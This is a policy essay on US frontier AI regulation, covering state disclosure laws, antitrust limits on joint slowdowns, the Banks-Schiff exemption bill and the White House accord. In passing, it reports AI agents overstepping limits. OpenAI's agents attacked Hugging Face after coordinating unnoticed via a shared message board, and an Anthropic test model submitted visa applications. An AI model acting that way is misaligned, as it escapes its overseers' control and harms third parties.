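Regulators have reacted more visibly than buyers or investors. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The resulting proposals include independent testing during training and a state power to shut down dangerous models (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). California could also cap the use of AI systems to build their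 successors. Such a cap could slow research directly, so the objection about China applies to it far more strongly than to SB 53.

This is roughly how the law's supporters expected disclosure to work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators write firmer rules. But the most important evidence of the first year came from a disclosure by OpenAI that the law did not require, at least as the state interprets it.

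Disclosure might speed up the race by showing companies how close their rivals are. Game-theory models differ on whether knowing this makes racers more or less careful. The public part of SB 53 probably makes little difference either way, because a developer publishes its report when it releases the model, and competitors can test the model that day. News about unreleased models could matter much more. If Google or Alibaba learned that OpenAI had automated most of its research, it might cut its own safety tests to catch up.

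California avoids most of this danger by keeping the quarterly summaries confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal models. Customers and investors can't react to what they don't see, so under confidentiality any pressure to slow down has to come from the government. Confidentiality still seems worthwhile for the most advanced internal models, because information about them would be most useful to rivals, provided that someone in the government can understand the reports and has the power to act on them. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can pass on the incident reports it receives, but it can't order a developer to stop.

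### One federal standard

Many companies and Republicans want a single national rule in place of state laws. Adam Thierer told Congress that a patchwork of costly state rules would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race with China (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country at the time. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that many state bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders, and that these costs outweigh the local benefits. The White House has also called for a "minimally burdensome" federal regime and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

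Frontier developers face less of a patchwork of disclosure rules than that number of bills suggests, because most of the bills concern other uses of AI and the three frontier laws share the same thresholds and nearly the same frameworks. Lawyers disagree about how to describe these laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard". The second description fits better, because a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The remaining differences are two registrations and one audit. The laws also let state agencies accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own, so Congress could remove much of the duplication without overriding the state laws.

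A federal law could improve on three state laws by covering developers that avoid those states, and federal agencies are better placed than a state emergency office to protect secrets from foreign spies. But Congress might adopt the weakest version and forbid states to strengthen it. Because of that risk, Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes SB 53 as the national standard, since it doesn't require audits.

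The case for federal control gets stronger as the rules move beyond disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so a California limit on AI that builds its own successors could slow much of the country's frontier AI development without a vote in Congress. A decision that could shorten the national lead by months belongs with the federal government, which can also negotiate with Beijing. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. If the courts struck down the state laws, or Congress overrode them, before a federal law replaced them, developers would have no general legal duty to report even a catastrophe.

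## Antitrust rulings and the dispute over an exemption for AI firms

Frontier developers could agree to slow down without waiting for Congress to pass a law. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to hold back their next models for three months, none of them would lose customers to the other two. But such an agreement could violate American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and it makes no exception for agreements that also make people safer.

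### Why a joint slowdown is legally risky

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. If two bakeries fix the price of bread, a judge won't ask whether the price was fair. The same goes for competitors who divide up customers or agree to produce less. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Under this rule, a court would probably allow two bakeries to develop a better oven together.

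A joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. If a court saw it that way, it would condemn the pause without considering its purpose, as the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. It still applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised college football, because teams can't play one another without some cooperation, but the NCAA lost even under that standard. AI developers could hardly argue that they need the same exception, since each of them can build a model alone.

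Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an association whose ethics code barred engineers from bidding on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so a defendant can't argue that its industry is too dangerous for competition.

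The ruling leaves room for some safety agreements. If developers adopt a common test and publish the results, customers can compare models more easily, which helps competition. A joint pause is harder to defend in court, because the argument for it is that competition itself pushes companies to release dangerous models. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. That is possible, but few company lawyers would want to rely on it.

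The penalties make AI companies more cautious still. The Justice Department can prosecute flagrant violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and a court can make any one participant pay the whole amount. If a hypothetical six-month pause cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each, their losses would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. That is only about two days of Anthropic's revenue, so for the largest companies the years of litigation and the risk of prosecution probably matter more than the money.

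### The carmakers' agreement on smog controls

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 the carmakers had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They shared patents without royalties, agreed to publicise discoveries together and chose common dates for fitting new devices.

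According to the complaint, the carmakers could have equipped 1962 models nationwide with a device that captures engine fumes, but agreed to wait until 1963. They also told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964, the state approved four devices made by other companies, and the carmakers then fitted their own to the 1966 models.

The automakers settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and made them license their existing patents free of charge. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether their agreement had been illegal, so the case is better evidence of what the government will challenge in court than of what the law forbids.

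Much of the carmakers' agreement would have looked like responsible cooperation, since sharing patents usually speeds up a technology. But they also promised that none of them would introduce the technology before the others, which made the agreement harmful. AI developers could repeat this mistake without pausing development, by adopting a common safety test and agreeing that no company would do more than it required. That limit would remove their reason to be more careful than their competitors, whereas an agreed minimum would leave each company free to do more.

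Unlike the carmakers, who kept selling cars while they delayed the safeguard, AI developers in a joint pause would delay the product until the safeguard was ready. A judge may find that difference in aim persuasive, but after *Professional Engineers* a good motive isn't enough to make an agreement lawful.

### From sharing warnings to agreed limits

Sharing data about attackers carries the least legal risk, because no company sells less as a result. If Google tells OpenAI which accounts are copying its models, OpenAI can block the same accounts. The companies could also exchange hashed prompts, short fingerprints of the text users send, to check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

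Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said antitrust concerns had made members wary of discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. This is hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg report, cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), that the three companies were already working together against Chinese copying in April. Perhaps they had cooperated only on identifying the copiers.

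Shared tests carry somewhat more risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that antitrust concerns may explain this limit. A company that tests a competitor's unreleased model learns what is coming and roughly when, and could time its own launch accordingly. Companies that write a shared standard could also design it to exclude a rival.

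Agreements to limit training or release carry the most legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone finds a fix. If each company decides independently whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

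Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they are also the best evidence that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be safer for the firms in court, but nobody could rely on them to follow it.

OpenAI's charter already commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent, and a court might then treat their arrangement as an agreement to limit output.

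| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data about attackers and copying | Low | Same or longer |
| Common safety tests | Low to moderate | Little |
| Joint limits on who may use a new model | High | Same or longer |
| One auditor that can order pauses | High | Shorter if training stops |
| Contract to pause training | Highest | Shorter |

### Legal routes that already exist

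A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, issues similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered vulnerability. Neither prevents a lawsuit by customers or a state.

Another route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government of their venture. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them.

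The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. The president can ask companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps provide for national defence, and anyone who follows it has a legal defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. Officials chair the meetings and keep a transcript. The Trump administration used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment during the pandemic.

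A joint delay by AI firms could qualify if its purpose were, for example, to protect power grids from cyberattack. But Congress wrote the law mainly to increase the supply of things the country needs, and an agreement to supply less would not suit that purpose well. The agreement would also need a president who wanted a slowdown.

| Route | Who must act | Protection from customers' lawsuits | Could it cover a joint delay? |
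|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | None | Yes, if the Department is willing |
| Joint-research law | Companies, by giving notice | Limits damages | No |
| Standards law | Standards body, by giving notice | Limits damages for the body only | No |
| Defense Production Act | President and attorney general | A defence in court | Possibly |
| New exemption | Congress | A defence in court | Yes |

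A new exemption could be modeled on the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Many companies remained nervous because private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress enacted the exemption 20 months after the announcement, which in the AI race is long enough for several generations of models.

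### The Banks-Schiff bill

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. By 2026 he chaired the FTC, and in the first half of that year the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The research organisation RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others asked the agencies to cover AI safety. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said at Semafor's conference in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but that his division had to crack down on unlawful collaboration.

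Some members of Congress wanted to go further than guidelines. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an exemption as an amendment to another bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On July 13, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, submitted a similar amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Ten days later, they introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

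The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks. These include theft or distillation by China and three other countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce these risks. The earlier amendments protected only sharing information to coordinate a delay, which left some doubt about whether they also protected the agreement to delay.

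Before a joint delay begins, the companies must send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They don't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose. The notice isn't made public, so customers might not know that the companies agreed to a delay.

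Banks' office (2026), in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, promised that the bill "explicitly prohibits price-fixing", boycotts and similar conduct. But the bill's list of forbidden conduct applies only to the exchange of information. For joint delays, the main protection against such conduct is the rule about purpose. If several companies agreed to delay their models and also to deny computing power to any start-up that refused to join, a court would have to decide whether the boycott served safety.

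Google and conservative groups such as the Heritage Foundation supported the bill. An article in Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse very unlikely. Its writers helped develop an earlier version of the proposal, and their institute advised the sponsors, so they are not neutral.

The defence bill was the most promising way to enact an exemption because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Gold (2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but the article's title, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes only an attempt. In November, experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption. The separate Senate bill and its House companion, *H.R. 9914* (2026), went to the two judiciary committees in July and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes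 them.

### Amodei's request and the lawsuit

The dispute became public on September 12, when Amodei published his essay proposing that the leading developers slow down together. He asked the government to mediate safety talks between the developers "or at least enable" the talks with a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

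The reaction in Washington was hostile. On September 15, Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and deferred to President Trump on AI policy, so this wasn't a formal refusal. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes much the same attitude in the administration. Ferguson had wanted to keep the old guidelines on collaboration, so he may still accept guidance that stops short of an exemption.

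On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok. They filed the case in federal court in Northern California on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

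According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several laboratories as early evidence of coordination, but it may help the companies because it called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

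The plaintiffs also have to show that an agreement existed. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint needs facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. Four executives who praise the same idea in public could have made a deal, or they could simply share an opinion. Subscribers would also need to show that they lost something, which was difficult six days after the essay appeared. The case looks weak on the facts reported so far. No ruling on whether it could proceed had been reported by early December.

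Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating. These companies had only made public statements, without signing a contract or setting a date, and they were sued within a week. Reassurance from Ferguson would not have prevented the lawsuit, because customers can sue regardless of the agencies' views.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a safety agreement to slow the release of new capabilities should receive special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One wanted binding regulation of AI instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not put safety first. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, in which case guidance could do little for a joint pause. At least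 one was open to an exemption, fearing that anything less would gradually weaken the law.

The Chamber chose the panel and quotes the answers without names, so they are weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think. They do suggest that opposition to an exemption extends beyond the Trump administration.

### Whether an exemption would entrench the leaders

Ferguson complained that AI companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Senator Ted Cruz accused them of trying to lock in their "monopoly status", and Senator Josh Hawley refused to let three or four of the world's most powerful companies "collude together" (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*).

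A past case gives them some support. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used American safety code. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, and they packed the standards body's annual meeting with new members who voted as instructed. The meeting voted 394 to 390 against plastic. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. One of the Chamber's experts warned of this kind of episode, in which industries set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

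An agreement to slow down differs in that, by itself, it would help outsiders. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused for three months while Meta and a dozen start-ups kept working, the others would gain ground. The leaders would be safe from challenge only if something else held outsiders back, such as an expensive licence or a shortage of chips. Ferguson's argument depends on this combination of regulation and an exemption, which makes it stronger than the claim that an exemption alone creates a monopoly.

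The companies could still profit without excluding anybody. Three laboratories that stopped racing could keep charging for old models and spend less on training new ones. Customers would lose out because models would improve more slowly, and it would be hard to prove that the laboratories had stopped partly to save money. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the companies to publish each agreement, setting an expiry date and letting any developer join on the same terms, but the Banks-Schiff bill does none of these things.

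Cruz's simpler solution for executives who believe they are about to destroy the world was "How about, stop." A company can legally stop on its own. But in Gan's model of three laboratories, the risk of catastrophe falls far less when only one almost stops than when all three do. The plaintiffs' preference for individual restraint has the same weakness. Their point that private companies shouldn't set the rules is harder to answer, and it is a reason to prefer a law that binds every developer over an exemption for a few.

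### What an exemption would do to the American lead

An antitrust exemption removes a legal barrier for American companies but does not by itself slow anyone down. Its effect on the US lead depends on what the companies then agree to do.

Some agreements between AI companies could lengthen the US lead over China. American companies could jointly limit new models to trusted partners at first, which would delay Chinese distillation, according to an article in Just Security. A company acting alone achieves less, because a copier needs access to only one of several similar models. If four companies have comparable models and each independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do so is 41 percent. An agreement could raise that chance to nearly 100 percent.

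If such an agreement delayed Chinese access by two months while American research continued, the lead could grow by up to two months. In practice the gain might be small. White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, despite Anthropic's precautions and 18 days of export controls on Fable. Meserole told Congress that distillation had helped reduce the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. His starting figure seems high, since Epoch AI estimates that the lead has averaged seven months since 2023, so stopping distillation probably wouldn't restore a lead of a year or more.

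An agreement to pause training would not bind Chinese developers, so the objection that slowing down lets a rival win applies in full. If Chinese progress continued as before, a three-month pause would take three months off a lead of four to eight months. That would be a substantial loss, but some of the lead would remain. A second pause might eliminate it.

American companies outside the agreement would reduce the loss of the national lead. Suppose the three leading laboratories paused for three months and Meta, two months behind them, kept working. Meta would reach the frontier after two months and then move it forward, so the country would lose two months instead of three. But Meta would also be building the kind of model the others had paused to avoid building, which would defeat the purpose of the pause.

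Under the Banks-Schiff bill, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a joint delay by showing that it would probably increase the risks the bill covers. One of these is that China will develop or deploy AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. An attorney general who thought a delay would let China catch up could therefore try to block it on that ground, though a judge would want evidence of how large the lead was and how quickly it would shrink.

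Private agreements are also easier to end than laws. If a Chinese model caught up in the second month of a pause, the companies could resume training that week, while ending a pause ordered by Congress might require another vote. This flexibility makes a long, accidental loss of the lead less likely, but it also gives each company an excuse to quit whenever a good Chinese model appears.

An American exemption would not bind foreign regulators or foreign developers. The European Union and China apply their competition laws to agreements made abroad that affect their own markets. The EU could investigate a joint delay by companies that sell AI in Europe even if the US government had approved it, and China could use an investigation as leverage in a trade dispute.

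However, the bill's protection can also cover foreign companies, though it excludes foreign powers. A privately owned Chinese developer could therefore join a pause without exposing its American partners to an antitrust claim, if the pause met the bill's other conditions. An exemption could remove one obstacle to a deal that slowed both sides, but it would give the Chinese developer no reason to sign.

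Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering developers to stop when their models reach specified danger levels. Felstead points out that companies obeying a law are not conspiring, so they would need no exemption. Unlike a private agreement, such a law would also bind Meta and the start-ups. But it would reduce the national lead more, because no American company could keep developing more advanced models while the others waited.

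## The record of industry safety agreements and the firms outside them

AI companies have made several safety agreements without an antitrust exemption, mostly promising to test, publish and report rather than to slow down. These promises carry little legal risk, and a company can keep them even if its competitors don't. Companies have made fewer promises to stop work on a dangerous model, and have found those harder to keep.

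### From the first pledges to Anthropic's change of policy

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, protect model weights from theft and share information about risks. Nine more joined over the following year. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored all sixteen on public evidence that they had kept these promises. The companies averaged a little over 50 percent overall and only 17 percent on protecting weights, though a company might reasonably keep its security arrangements private.

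In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries each promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. One signatory was China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Several companies, including Zhipu and France's Mistral, had published nothing by the February 2025 deadline, and they faced no penalty. A voluntary agreement can therefore include a Chinese developer, but it provides no way to enforce that developer's promises.

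Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that more capable models need. Under the policy, according to Semafor, Anthropic had to halt training once a model passed a set level of capability, unless it was sure that the model was safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

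Most of Anthropic's closest competitors were American, so this reason concerned the commercial race more than China. TIME also reported that the new policy still included a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's policy change is the clearest case of a company giving up a burdensome promise because others had not made it. But Anthropic had never announced that it was stopping a training run under the old policy, so nobody learned how many customers or researchers it would have lost by stopping.

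### Calls for a brake on everyone

Five months later, Anthropic's leaders asked for a way to slow the whole industry. On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,293 signatures within two days, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

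The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that no such tools existed because every company and country faces pressure not to be the first to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, but this committed neither to any delay.

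Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the attack. A company's promise to supervise its models carefully is worth less if it can miss something like that.

Amodei had himself objected in January 2026 that if companies in democracies slowed down, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

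His essay also explains why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous one might behave, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Now they can study deception and cheating in real systems, and he thinks another year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

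1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the testing group METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines training as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
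3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second, and the third depends on the Chinese government. In November, Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on self-improving AI.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication. Musk and Hassabis gave their support, and Altman wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety measures "have significant costs". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as adding that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI also agreed to embedded evaluators, who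 would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

A few days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had called for national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessments and clear rules for reporting incidents. It also wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Any agreement on pace would need something like these measures, because companies can't show they have slowed down without an agreed way to measure speed. OpenAI offered to work on standards with other laboratories whether or not the government helped.

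Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Huang had publicly opposed the idea two days before the essay. Both later helped shape the agreement that the companies actually signed.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

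Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord and circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, and Huang helped gather support. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight that the companies promised. None of the four limits how fast a company may train or release models.

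The accord set no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text allows that Congress might later turn the measures into law. Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

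The administration followed up on October 4, when Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and this incident prompted the task force's first action (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). In mid-October the task force told laboratories to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

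On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. The table lists the September promises with the new deadlines, which come from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Publish a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
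| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

A company can meet all the December deadlines by hiring people and announcing a plan. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord should still bring auditors into these companies before Illinois's first mandatory audits in 2028, but unlike the Illinois law, it is not backed by fines.

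### Who gains by staying outside

A free rider benefits from other people's restraint without restraining itself. The leading companies usually have the most to restrain. If they agree to slow down, companies outside the agreement benefit from the reduced risk and can keep working, offer customers a newer model and hire researchers who want to work on it. If those outsiders are American, the signatories lose business but the United States keeps its lead. The foreign free-rider objection is that the United States may lose ground too if the outsiders are Chinese.

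Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. According to Parekh, Nadella had supported Amodei's call for pacing two weeks earlier. Amazon makes the best American open-weight model, so it is a competitor as well as a supplier of computing power. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up run by Ilya Sutskever, did not sign either, although Sutskever signed the July letter. All six signatories are American, so the accord covers no Chinese or European developer.

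By early December, no signatory had publicly blamed the accord for a loss of customers or staff. The measured gap with China offers little evidence of whether the accord set American firms back. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot had announced the newer model less than four weeks after the accord, so it had probably done most of the work before anyone signed. UK AISI judged the gap in hacking ability to be broadly unchanged.

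The accord is a poor test of the objection because its signatories did not slow down in any way that outsiders could exploit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seemed to expect its business to slow. On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced a range of products meant to make AI more independent and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

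A better test came in June, when the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, by Parekh's count. Its competitors could keep selling theirs, at least until the government restricted OpenAI's as well. In September, Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, still described Anthropic as winning the race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* So a leader can survive a few weeks without selling its best models, but this is little evidence of how it would fare after a year of slower research.

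The worry that staff would leave a slower laboratory is more plausible when the rival is domestic than when it is foreign. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and that competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure sums. Someone with an offer like that could leave within weeks, and joining another company in San Francisco is easier than leaving the country to work in Hangzhou. If an agreement covered Google and OpenAI but not Microsoft, the two firms might therefore lose more researchers to Microsoft than to any Chinese developer.

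Foreign firms outside the agreements also depend partly on the companies they are chasing. The newsletter essay *America First* argues that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too, since their developers get some of their progress from the American frontier. It adds that companies could publish new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would protect the national lead but do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, AI improving itself inside a laboratory.

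Another way to deal with firms outside an agreement is to give them a reason to join. Salib suggests that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses an agreement on the pace of AI development. Private companies can't make that threat, so an industry agreement that needs Chinese participation also needs the US government's backing.

### Promises that depend on the lead

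A company can limit its losses by promising restraint only while it is safely ahead. Some safety policies already contain exceptions of this kind. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must disclose the adjustment publicly. The exception applies whether the other developer is American or Chinese.

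A promise aimed at the foreign objection would lapse only when a foreign rival came within a stated distance. Suppose the lead is *L* months and the promise ends when it falls to *F* months. If American progress runs at a fraction *p* of its normal rate, and a share *k* of the loss passes on to Chinese developers, the promise lasts for

(*L* − *F*)/((1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)) months.

With a lead of six months, a limit of three months and American progress at three-quarters of its normal rate, the promise lasts one year if *k* is zero and two years if *k* is 0.5. With *k* at zero, it lasts 20 months if the lead is eight months, but only about a week if the lead is 93 days, as Raschka estimates.

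The measure can also fluctuate. By Raschka's figures, a three-month limit would have ended the promise on November 4 and brought it back into force by December 3, only because no better open-weight model had appeared in between. Companies can't plan research around a rule like that. They could average the gap over several releases and let a government body such as CAISI measure it with private tests.

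Companies could game even a careful measure of whether Chinese developers have caught up. An American company that wanted to abandon its promise could point to a public test on which Chinese models do unusually well. A Chinese developer that wanted American companies to stay slow could keep its best model private, and the promise would still bind them after the developer had caught up.

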